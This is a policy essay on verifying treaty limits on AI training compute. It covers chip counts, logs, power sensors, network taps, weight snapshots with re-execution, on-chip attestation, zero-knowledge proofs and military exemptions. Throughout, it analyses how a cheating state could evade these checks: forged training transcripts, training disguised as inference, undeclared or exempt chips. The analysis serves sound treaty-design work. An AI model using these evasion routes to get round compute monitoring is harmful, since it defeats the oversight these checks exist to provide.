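Locations are the first concern because the damage from revealing them lasts. A state can change its chip total within months by buying more, but it can't easily move a data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Baker considers the problem manageable, because nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. The comparison is less persuasive for a classified computer inside a military base, whose existence the count might reveal to a rival. Scher and Thiergart expect inspections of government sites that run classified networks to be politically difficult, and advise states not to put AI data centres in sensitive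 military facilities.

For a state under export controls, smuggled chips might be among the most sensitive things a count could reveal. A chip's manufacturer knows which customer first bought each serial number, and could match the declared chips to those sales. Declaring a hash of each serial number, a short code computed from the number that nobody can reverse in practice, would not prevent this, because the manufacturer could hash every serial number it has ever issued and look for matches. The inspectorate would have to mix a secret key into each number before hashing it. The manufacturer could then no longer trace the chip, but the same chip would still always produce the same code, so inspectors would notice if a state listed it twice. Inspectors would still read some real serial numbers during visits, and the host would have to trust them to report only whether each one matched.

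Delayed reporting helps protect factory output and national totals, which become less sensitive as they age, but it does little to protect addresses. The delay must apply only to what other governments receive, because an inspectorate that got figures three months late could miss an entire training run.

These remedies all rely on an inspectorate that does not pass on everything it learns. If rivals inspect each other directly, the host can still give aggregate figures, but the visiting inspectors will learn the address of every site they enter. A count therefore exposes few secrets if a state's AI chips are mostly legal purchases in well-known commercial buildings, but much more if the state has smuggled stock, a young chip industry and AI chips on military bases.

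### Chips missing from the count

So far the inspectors have dealt with chips that appear on a list. Suppose now that factory and sales records show a million chips entering a country, but the country declares only 950,000. Sampling the declared chips cannot help, because every one of them may be exactly where it should be. With the same assumptions as before, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, 40% utilisation and 90 days, the missing 5% could perform:

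50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about four times the computation that went into Llama 3.1 405B and more than 150 times MIRI's limit.

A chip count alone could rule out a prohibited run only if it were very accurate. At the same speed, about 320 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of the million. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could lose track of about 3,200, or 0.3%. Ordinary wear could exceed both margins. If owners replace 0.45% of their chips each year, as at the supercomputing centre, a country with a million chips discards about 4,500 annually. Inspectors would need proof that those chips were broken or destroyed, which is why Baker's design includes inspections of scrapping facilities.

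A gap in the records may be innocent, since owners lose paperwork, resellers go out of business, and chips go abroad without anyone updating the registry. Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody has kept a central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. The first count would probably have large gaps even if every state were honest, and the other side could not tell an error from a violation without investigating further.

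To look further, inspectors would have to go to places that the state did not declare. Baker proposes identifying suspicious sites with satellites and intelligence, then checking them through challenge inspections. Fifty thousand H100s in one place would need about 65 megawatts and would be hard to miss, but the same chips spread over smaller sites might not stand out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts each. More than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI. A search based on size and power use would therefore lead inspectors to many buildings that contain no AI chips, including some that contain other secrets.

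The secrecy cost of a count is highest at undeclared sites. The host can prepare a declared data centre for inspection because it knows what the inspectors are coming to see. At an undeclared site, it has to prove that there are no AI chips, and covering sensitive equipment undermines that proof because a shrouded cabinet could hold some. Measuring the cabinet's power and heat might show whether any chips inside are running, but would not rule out chips that are switched off. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, counting declared chips improves detection while adding little to what the inspecting state would gain in a conflict, whereas searching for the last few per cent of chips adds much more to that gain.

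States can reduce the need for such searches by starting the count at the factory. Baker's design has at least five layers of defence against large numbers of chips at undeclared sites, and several of them work before a chip reaches a data centre. Tracking each new chip from production onwards would leave fewer gaps to explain later, but states with chip factories would have to reveal more about their output. Tracking would not help with chips bought before the registry began, so for those inspectors would depend on old sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers until the chips wore out or became too slow to matter.

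## What inspecting a training run reveals

To prove that it carried out no oversized training run, a state has to account for almost everything its AI chips did, including work unrelated to training. Inspectors must first know how many chips the state has, so it has to reveal what a chip count would reveal, in addition to any information it gives up by accounting for the chips' work.

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 6.9 million of these, so the owner has to explain at least 14.7 million, or 68%, before inspectors can rule out such a run. With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the share rises to 97%. For a country with a million such chips, it is 99.7% at the higher limit and 99.97% at the lower one. Unless the treaty exempts military and intelligence computing, the country can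 leave very little of it unexplained.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state would choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect. Detailed evidence about declared runs can't make up for a poor count of chips, because the state would train on the uncounted chips instead.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that later designs build on. Under this scheme, software on each chip occasionally saves part of the model held in the chip's memory, the data centre keeps records of how the model was trained, and governments maintain a register of who owns every chip.

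Baker and colleagues widened the approach to six "layers" of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle establish compliance without the others. The team reviewed published research and interviewed 18 specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They used these interviews to find errors and answer technical questions, not to measure how many experts consider such verification feasible.

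### Company logs

The least intrusive evidence is a log the company keeps itself. A basic log would list each job's number of chips, start and finish times, utilisation and type of work. The company would hold the full log and give inspectors the totals. Inspectors would see no code or data, but job-by-job totals would reveal much of the company's schedule, including when its large runs began and ended and how it divided its chips between research and serving customers.

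The totals can also reveal the size of a model. Engineers also call weights parameters, so the earlier rule of six FLOP per active weight and token becomes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company discloses a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a rival learns that it used 15 trillion tokens:

3.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹

The model has about 340 billion parameters. If it uses only some of them for each token, 340 billion is the number of active parameters, and the total could be several times larger. The rule is approximate, so the estimate could easily be wrong by tens of billions.

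Without the token count, the rival knows only that the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens is about 5.2 × 10²⁴. If it assumes that the company used between 20 and 100 tokens per parameter, it can work out that the model has roughly 230 to 510 billion parameters, and then estimate how much memory the model needs and what it costs to run. It learns nothing about the training data or how the company arranged the parameters, and it could not rebuild the model. A statement that the run was below the limit would reveal much less than the exact figure.

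Logs are easy to falsify. Some lies would be implausible, such as a large AI company claiming it used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, but a careful cheat would avoid those. Inspectors therefore need something to compare with the log. Baker and colleagues envisage declarations that include model weights, training code, training data, records of users' questions and intermediate results. A company would submit these only through technology that keeps them confidential, because a leak would expose nearly everything it wants to protect.

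### Power meters and limits on cabling

Sensors on chips or racks can record power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Computers that both sides trust then compare the readings with those expected from the logged jobs. According to Baker and colleagues, an undeclared job could show up if the logged jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips draw too much power, or the detailed pattern of readings looks wrong.

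As in a chip count, the readings show when a site is busy but contain no code or data. Detailed readings can also indicate the kind of work the chips are doing. For example, a chatbot's chips usually work harder and draw more power when processing a user's question than when writing the answer. The host could keep the raw readings on site and release only the result of the comparison.

A state could fake these patterns. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model by making the training 20% slower, which a government could accept. They propose a stronger test, in which an inspector reads the code of an approved job while measuring the power it draws. Later, the inspector checks only that the power pattern still matches. But the pattern is specific to each model, so a company that often changes its models would have to show its code often.

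Estimating FLOP from power use is also difficult. An AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, and chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A cheat could claim more repetition than took place and use the difference for a hidden job. Baker and colleagues therefore consider sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. Sensors alone seem unable to account for 99.7% of a country's chip-hours. Even reducing that margin might require one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions.

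Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that doesn't require inspectors to know what the chips are computing. Chips training a large model constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer text questions with a finished model. The host would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the networking equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone rewired it. The host would reveal its cabling but no code, and an intelligence agency could run any workload that fit in a pod.

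At 40% utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴. Pods therefore work better with a high limit than with one as strict as MIRI's. They would also hinder permitted work with images or video, and engineers may find ways to train over slower connections. Companies that want to do fairly large permitted runs could not put all their chips in pods. For chips not needed in such runs, pods may be the method that reveals the fewest secrets.

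### Network taps

A network tap records the data passing between chips. The host and inspectors would install taps, store a random sample of the traffic, and use trusted computers to check whether the sample matches the declared job. The sample could include training data, parts of the model and the small programs, called kernels, that tell each chip what to calculate. If the chips were serving customers, it could also include their questions.

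A tap therefore records many of the secrets that a power meter misses. From the kernels and the traffic pattern, an analyst could probably work out much of a model's architecture and how the company trained it. Sampling reduces the exposure, but the connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, and those between individual chips carry roughly ten times as much. A model with 340 billion parameters takes up about 680 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one server connection carries that much data in about seven seconds.

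The host would want the recordings to stay in sealed devices on its premises until the trusted computers analyse them. It would also worry that the devices might have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same simple, open design in every country, letting the host take apart a random sample of the taps, and physically limiting what each one can transmit.

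A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, at least with the computers that analyse the recordings. A company might accept this for a commercial training run, but an intelligence agency would have much more reason to refuse, since the encryption may be meant to protect its work from the state that wants to inspect it.

### Weight snapshots and re-execution

Shavit's scheme records less traffic but requires a fuller history of each run. It works as follows:

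1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in its memory. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in false weights beforehand.
2. The owner stores this snapshot, while the chip keeps a hash of it. The owner can't change the snapshot later without the hash failing to match.
3. The owner also keeps a training transcript, consisting of the settings, the training data in the order of use and periodic copies of the full set of weights. Inspectors receive only hashes of these.
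4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes. They can visit the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site.
5. The owner loads the real transcript onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted and guard. The cluster compares it with the hashes, repeats a few short stretches of the training and reports whether the results are close enough to the recorded weights. It can then check whether the run obeyed the limit.

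Repeating part of a declared computation in this way is called re-execution. It spares the inspectors from repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. The lower the limit on training compute, the more chips they have to inspect. For an owner of 100,000 H100s that each save a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. They would need about 24,000 to have the same chance of detecting a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

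The owner keeps all the readable records, and the inspectors should get only hashes and the results, but even hashes can reveal something. In Shavit's scheme, the owner reports a sequence of hashes of the training data points, so inspectors could count them, estimate the number of tokens and use the earlier formula to work out the model's size. As with chip serial numbers, a rival could also hash a guess and look for a match, which would show whether the company had trained on a particular public text. Mixing a secret into the data before hashing would prevent this matching, but inspectors could still count the hashes.

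The scheme also exposes small experiments. A snapshot of part of a model does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner needs a transcript for every run that used an inspected chip. Laboratories use small runs to test ideas for their next models. A limit on the largest runs could therefore bring a company's newest methods into the trusted cluster, even if the company never came close to the limit.

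Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until researchers found one, which would leave inspectors with no assurance about those chips. Baker and colleagues extend re-execution to finished models answering questions and to many programs that do not involve AI. For example, a trusted cluster could repeat part of a physics simulation from one saved state to the next. Inspectors could then account for more chips, but AI companies would have to keep users' questions for inspection, and a weapons laboratory would have to load its simulations onto a cluster that a rival had helped to build.

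Forged transcripts are a more serious problem for the inspectors. The owner knows what happened in the real run and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the run. Shavit left detecting such forgeries as an open problem. Later research, which Baker and colleagues summarise, added several tests. Inspectors can check that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, and that each saved model had memorised the data it saw most recently. Random ordering defeats forgeries that need carefully arranged data, but it isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

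A cheat could also write false training code that copies in weights from a prohibited run. To catch this, the cluster has to examine the code, and the company may have to rewrite it in a prescribed form. Other tests require intermediate calculations or evidence of where the data came from. Detecting more forgeries therefore requires a company to put more of its methods into the cluster.

### Attestation by the chips

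On-chip attestation uses the chips themselves to record what they ran. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only with approved system software. For each job, this software signs a certificate confirming, for example, that specific code and data produced a specific model. The chip could also count its certificates, so that inspectors would notice if the owner withheld one.

Inspectors would hold the certificates, while the code and data could stay with the owner. A certificate need only show that a job was within the limit, although Daley's warning about long series of attestations applies here too. The software poses the larger risk because it has access to everything on the chip. Baker and colleagues describe this layer as offering the most transparency. A hidden flaw in it could expose weights, training data or an intelligence agency's work, and the host might never find out.

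Such security features have a mixed record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's features in 2024. A treaty between rivals makes the problem harder, because a state may not trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it or the owner who controls it. China and the United States would each have to rely on security features in the other's chips. Fixing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

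A possible compromise is to leave the AI chip as it is and put a separate secure processor beside it, inside a case that disables the chip if opened. The processor could monitor the chip's work or block prohibited jobs. Designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

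If a chip fitted with a secure case reliably blocked prohibited training runs, inspectors would no longer need to know where the chip was. This is the main exception to the rule that inspecting runs generally exposes secrets in addition to those exposed by counting chips. But somebody would first have to find all the existing chips and fit the cases, and monitor the factories that make new chips. The host would also give an outside body some power to stop its computers. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk, though a government might still refuse to run its defence systems on such chips.

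### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal violations that instruments miss. Under a whistleblower programme, employees would have regular private meetings with inspectors, who could show them some of their employer's declarations and ask whether these were true. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards might encourage them to speak. In ordinary interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistencies between different employees' accounts. To protect other secrets, both sides would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions.

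The information ends up in inspectors' notes and memories. An engineer who knows about an undeclared run probably also knows the model's design, the sources of its data and the planned release date. An agreed list of questions limits what inspectors may ask, but an employee can still say more. The host has even less control over what national intelligence, the sixth layer, collects, since a spy has no reason to stop at evidence about compliance.

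Large projects give inspectors many possible witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding staff at Microsoft, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A secret government project could manage with fewer people and watch them closely, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number further. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how reliable these methods are. Their great advantage is that states could introduce them without waiting for new technology.

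### What the host still has to trust

Most of the technical methods depend on checking records that inspectors never read. Hash commitments, like those for the training transcript, are the simplest protection. The host has to trust that nobody can guess the contents of a hashed record. A matching hash proves to inspectors that the company has not changed the record since hashing it, but the record may have been false from the start.

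A trusted cluster needs two rings of security. In the inner ring, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers. In the outer ring, the host's guards control the space around them, block cables and radio signals, and search everyone who leaves. Baker and colleagues note that a host already accepts the risk of bribed guards in its own data centres. A trusted cluster adds a rival's equipment, which may be able to send out data in ways the guards don't know about. The inspectors face a similar problem if they need the host's type of chip to repeat the host's calculations, because that chip may contain a backdoor.

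Confidential computing uses a feature of the chip instead of the guarded room. Each side encrypts its information so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can use it, and the chip signs the result. Inspectors could test a company's model without receiving its weights or revealing their tests to the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Both sides have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which is much easier for a British agency and an American company than for the United States and China.

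Limiting the output to yes or no reduces what can leave the protected computer, provided inspectors can't choose their questions freely. Suppose they know that a run took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP and may repeatedly ask whether it exceeded a figure of their choice. Ten answers would give them its size to within about half a per cent. A treaty can prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance. Inspectors may still want to keep some of their other tests secret, since a cheat could prepare for known ones. The host would then know how much information was leaving but wouldn't know what it revealed.

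A false alarm could also lead to further disclosure, so a host has to consider what it might have to reveal after one as well as during a normal inspection. Two honest repetitions of the same training differ slightly because of random variation in the hardware, and inspectors who allow too little difference will raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings by asking for clarification, then investigating further or demanding more intrusive checks.

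Several of these methods also depend on technology that does not yet work well enough. Baker and colleagues list the following problems, among others:

| Method | What engineers still need to solve |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Identify the code, model and data when the owner has disguised them, and confirm that a chip matches its published design |
| Network taps | Show from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared job |
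| Physical sensors | Predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should use |
| Re-execution | Detect code and data designed to fake a run |
| Protective equipment | Build trusted clusters and tamper-proof cases for servers |

The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, describes plausible ways to address every difficulty it identifies. But it also says that most of these problems had received little or no research by early 2025, and that until this changes, states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors.

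States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely more on giving inspectors access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code on the chips directly, which requires little new technology but gives up most of the secrecy that the other methods try to preserve. States could begin less intrusively, with pods, logs and interviews.

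## Tests of monitoring designed to protect secrets

Engineers have begun to build and test parts of monitoring systems that would better protect a host's secrets. Some of these systems check training, while others check that a finished model is answering questions as declared. The second kind also helps inspectors verify a limit on training runs, because chips that spent their time answering questions were not training a model.

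### Repeating finished work

Amodo Design, an engineering company, works on re-execution. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, a short 2026 news article, this would let outside auditors confirm that a data centre is running a model they have approved instead of training a new one. The article gives no model size, error rate or overhead, so it is evidence of the company's aim but not of how well the method works.

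Checking a finished model's answers in this way is easier than checking training. The model's weights stay the same from one answer to the next, so a trusted cluster can load them once and then needs only the questions, the answers and a few settings. A million tokens of text take up a few megabytes. To repeat a stretch of training, the cluster needs the weights as they were when that stretch began, which is about 680 gigabytes per stretch for the 340-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

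Small numerical differences cause more trouble in training too. Chips round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Software can keep the order the same for most operations, but not where parts of a chip race to update the same number. Tee and Happel used such races to tell chips apart, but here the races are a problem. Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so a small difference carries forward. An operator could remove the differences by keeping every program and version involved the same, but then honest companies would have to delay updates and give up some speed.

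Matching results would still not prove that the declared work was the real work. Baker and colleagues want a declaration to be both faithful, meaning that running the declared workload produces the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the declaration without running that workload. A test with an honest operator measures only faithfulness. To test uniqueness, somebody has to try to cheat, for example by joining pieces of different training runs and presenting them as one. Baker and colleagues would also require any model that answers questions on a large scale to have a declared training history. Inspectors checking a finished model could then trace it back to its training records.

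*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* requires that hardware enforce checks on finished models without relying on trust in any existing hardware, a standard its author considers right for international agreements. The author lists measures that would make such checks likely to slow secret training substantially, but knew of no prototype that had reached the necessary thresholds. It is therefore unclear whether states could introduce such checks quickly.

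False alarms can hide cheating, and investigating them can expose honest work. In an invented example, inspectors test 1,000 random samples of work a day in a country with a million AI chips, and 0.1% of honest samples fail because of rounding or faulty hardware. Over 90 days they should expect about 90 false alarms, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by 10. If the state hid prohibited work in 0.02% of its chip-hours, it would add about 18 alarms, which might not stand out. That hidden work, about 430,000 chip-hours, would supply about 60% of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 6% of a run of 10²⁵. Inspectors could investigate every alarm, but most of the investigations would expose honest work.

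Scher and Thiergart think a major downside of re-execution is that code must be allowed into the trusted cluster. They expect that in some circumstances this code would be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design on MIRI's website, is meant to reduce how much equipment the two sides have to trust. Fast chips would repeat the computation being checked, while separate, much simpler devices would hash the records, compare the results and control what leaves the room. Neither side would have to trust the fast chips, which are the hardest to inspect for backdoors. The simple devices would still need testing against a state that could buy copies and practise attacks on them in private.

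### Attestation from protected areas of a chip

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip designed so that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter it. According to the company, as reported by Free Times, the software can confirm whether a specific model is running or whether the chip is being used for training, and it sends out only a yes or no. The company's chief executive, Kristian Rönn, says the design protects trade secrets and users' privacy. The article cites no independent test of these claims.

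If the software works as described, it would reveal very little to inspectors, but a yes-or-no answer about training would not show whether a run was too large. Suppose 1,000 H100s report that they have been training for 29 days. At 40% utilisation, they could have carried out one run of 10²⁴ FLOP or fifty small experiments. To distinguish between these, the software would also have to report which chips worked on the same model, and that would reveal how a laboratory organises its experiments.

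Companies can already use protected environments on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips for less sensitive work, but a state under inspection could spend months attacking the chips in its own buildings. Free Times also reports that neither Lucid's method nor Amodo's can detect training in hidden data centres, and that both depend on the inspected party's goodwill. Lucid's software might therefore suit a company proving a claim to its own government or a customer before it suits two hostile states.

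### Classifying work from power and network readings

A classifier that could recognise training from power use or network traffic would let inspectors work without seeing the code. If they relied on it alone, it would need to be extremely accurate. A million AI chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, so a classifier with a 1% error rate would mislabel 21.6 million chip-hours, about three times what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses and 31 times what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses.

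Even a very good average score on ordinary jobs could be misleading, because anyone cheating would disguise their training. A convincing test would include people who try to disguise training and have plenty of time and knowledge of how the classifier works. A less accurate classifier could still be a cheap warning system that helped inspectors decide where to look more closely.

More detailed readings would make the classifier better, but they could also reveal the model's design. Security researchers have recovered parts of the structure of neural networks, such as the number and type of their layers, from side channels, which are unintended signals in a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and the timing of its operations. Much of this research used small models on single devices that the researchers controlled, so it does not show how much an inspector could learn from thousands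 of chips training one large model. But inspectors, unlike most spies, would have the host's permission to keep sensors beside its chips for months.

The host could limit the leak by having the meter record less detail. A chip computes each layer of a model in a small fraction of a second, so keeping only one-minute averages would blur the layers together, but it would also lose some of the detail that helps to tell training from other work. Engineers would have to measure both effects on the same sensor before either side could judge whether a given setting was acceptable.

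### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an inspector that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a company could prove that a training run stayed below the limit without giving its code or weights to a trusted cluster. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, so it cannot change them later. It then runs a long calculation to produce the proof, and the inspector runs a much shorter one to check it.

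The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, from 2024, cites a system that took more than eight minutes to prove that a finished model had processed just 20 images correctly. According to the paper, practical proofs of training then existed only for simple tasks such as linear and logistic regression. It favours having a third party, such as a non-profit organisation, audit the training instead. That takes less computation, but both sides must again find an auditor they trust.

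*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to language models, but only to LoRA, a light form of further training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small tables of numbers beside each large one. The size of the small tables depends on a setting called the rank. For a large table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

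With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the system took an average of 16.8 seconds to prove one training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Peak memory use rose from 23.6 to 37.9 gigabytes. Doubling the rank therefore nearly doubled the time. Checking was very cheap:

| What the proof covers | Size of the proof | Time to check it on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | 220 kilobytes | 7.6 milliseconds |
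| 10,000 steps | 2.6 megabytes | 132 milliseconds |
| The whole fine-tuning run | 4.1 megabytes | 181 milliseconds |

Almost all the work would fall on the host. At rank 8, the host would need nearly two days to prove 10,000 steps one after another, while an inspector could check the combined proof in about an eighth of a second.

Proving each step still takes far too much computation for a large run. If each step covers one sequence of 2,048 tokens and the model has 13 billion parameters, an H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 0.4 seconds for the training step itself, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter and token. A proof that takes 16.8 seconds on similar hardware would therefore need about 40 chips for every training chip. The ratio would be worse for a smaller model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also puts the saving from LoRA at roughly a factor of ten, so proving ordinary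 training, which changes all the weights, might require hundreds of chips for every training chip.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this problem by proving less. Its prototype uses AI chips to produce a proof about the finished model, covering a single pass of data through the model and none of the training steps, so the computation required doesn't grow with the length of the run. In tests, it certified models with about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest in the earlier proof-of-training systems used for comparison, and took less time than those systems needed to prove one training step of a much smaller model. The comparison relies on figures that each system's designers reported for their own models and datasets, so it is only a rough guide to relative speed.

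Leaving out the training steps is a serious limitation for a treaty, because a certificate that omits them cannot by itself show how many there were or how many FLOP they took. It might help to confirm what a company says about a declared model, but a state could certify one model and train a larger one elsewhere. Two of the earlier systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit, do prove individual steps, which is closer to what a limit on training runs requires, but the computation they need grows with each step. A third, DPproof, needs the auditor to stay online throughout, which a military data centre would be unlikely to accept, and it produces no proof that an inspectorate could pass on.

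*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* says that a treaty would need such a proof to show that the developer followed the declared procedure and how much computation it used, to keep everything else private, and to add less than 10% to the cost of training. The paper proposes a system to meet these requirements and says that earlier systems handle models of at most about 13 billion parameters, roughly a thirtieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It also says that earlier systems cover only finished models or LoRA, but this overlooks Kaizen and ZKAudit, which have proved ordinary training at small scale.

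The same paper describes a problem that faster chips would not solve. In most AI training, the chip rounds numbers after each operation, but earlier proof systems use a form of exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so their proofs cover a close imitation of the training calculation instead of the one the chip performed. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to allow, and a cheat might be able to exploit that allowance. The draft design on MIRI's website therefore relies for now on repeating samples of the work in isolated rooms, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option to use "if and when they mature".

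## How draft agreements treat military and intelligence computing

Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for large training runs, so a treaty written today would have to rely on checks that bring a rival's people or equipment close to the work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the most reason to refuse such checks. Drafters could exempt military and intelligence sites, count the chips there without examining what they do, replace most foreign inspectors with instruments, or require states to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

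MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has no general exemption for government computers. The 16-chip limit outside monitored facilities also applies to armed forces, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" among the groups of chips that need monitoring. It allows exceptions to the limit on training for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, whoever carries them out.

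These rules would affect even small military projects. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, and any larger training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For a run above that limit on sonar recordings, the United States Navy would have to open the recordings to the treaty's technical staff and the code to Chinese inspectors. The staff would work under supervision, the site would log what they looked at, and inspectors could not take away any data.

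### How large an exemption could be

A state could carry out an entire prohibited run at an exempt site, where inspectors would have no right to look. It could also test new training methods there, or have an existing model write training data for a permitted run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues expect that such synthetic data may become a growing part of training.

The damage depends on the number of exempt chips. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly groups of H100s would reach the limits in their draft agreement. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. Their draft also sets a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the treaty. The table extends their figures to that limit and to 10²⁵ FLOP.

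| Exempt H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

An exemption defeats a limit on training runs if the exempt chips can finish a prohibited run in the time the state is willing to wait. If a state would wait a year, the largest safe exemption is about 32 H100s for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 320 for 10²⁵ and 3,200 for 10²⁶. These totals are for the whole country, because a state could start a run at one exempt site and move the weights to another to continue it. Few intelligence agencies would accept a cap of 32 chips, but exempting 0.1% of a million chips, or 1,000, would allow a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 12 days.

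A fixed exemption also allows a state to train more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the exempt chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start. The draft would restrict research to slow this progress, but a state could continue the research at its exempt sites.

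There is still an argument for a small exemption because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a small fraction of the world's AI computing could fall within the checks' margin of error. If inspectors already cannot account for 3,000 of a country's million chips, exempting another 1,000 increases the uncertainty by only a third. But exempt chips are safer for a cheating state than hidden ones, because it can openly defend having chips at an exempt site, while a satellite or a whistleblower may expose hidden chips.

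### Counting chips without examining their use

A treaty that limits only the number of chips a state owns can be verified by counting chips alone. Under such a treaty, an intelligence agency could keep all its work secret as long as its chips were included in the national total.

Under a limit on training runs, the other side would learn from the chip count how large the exemption is. If a state declares 1,000 chips at classified sites, its rival knows that those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but not whether they have. Two states could agree to let each other keep the same number of uninspected chips, but if that number were large enough to be useful to an army, each would have to accept that the other could break the limit on runs.

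MIRI's draft would also keep the count of military chips up to date. A state would have to renew its register of chips, including how they are connected, every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval, so a rival would learn in advance that a particular base was expanding its computing.

The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any declared site within 12 hours. A warship at sea could hardly meet that condition, so a navy might have to keep its shipboard computers below the 16-chip limit.

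### Fewer inspectors and more instruments

For sites that matter to national security, MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their computers have nothing to do with AI. They still want proof that nobody is using these computers for prohibited training. They also warn that states may consider lighter checks at some sites unfair. *Article VII*, an online version of the draft's rules on chip use, also lets checks vary with a site's sensitivity, but it doesn't specifically offer less access for foreign inspectors.

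Barring foreign inspectors from a site might not be enough to protect its secrets. Scher and colleagues' technical body has a general duty to protect state secrets, but it "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. If it received a continuous power record from an American intelligence site, the Chinese government would receive it too. To prevent this, the host would have to keep the raw readings on site.

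If inspectors visited less often, a state that evaded the instruments would have more time to cheat. In the 90 days between quarterly visits, 1,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. To be sure of interrupting a run of that size, inspectors would have to visit 1,000 chips at least every 12 days and 10,000 chips about once a day. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at first because they think chip owners could probably get around remote monitoring with current technology.

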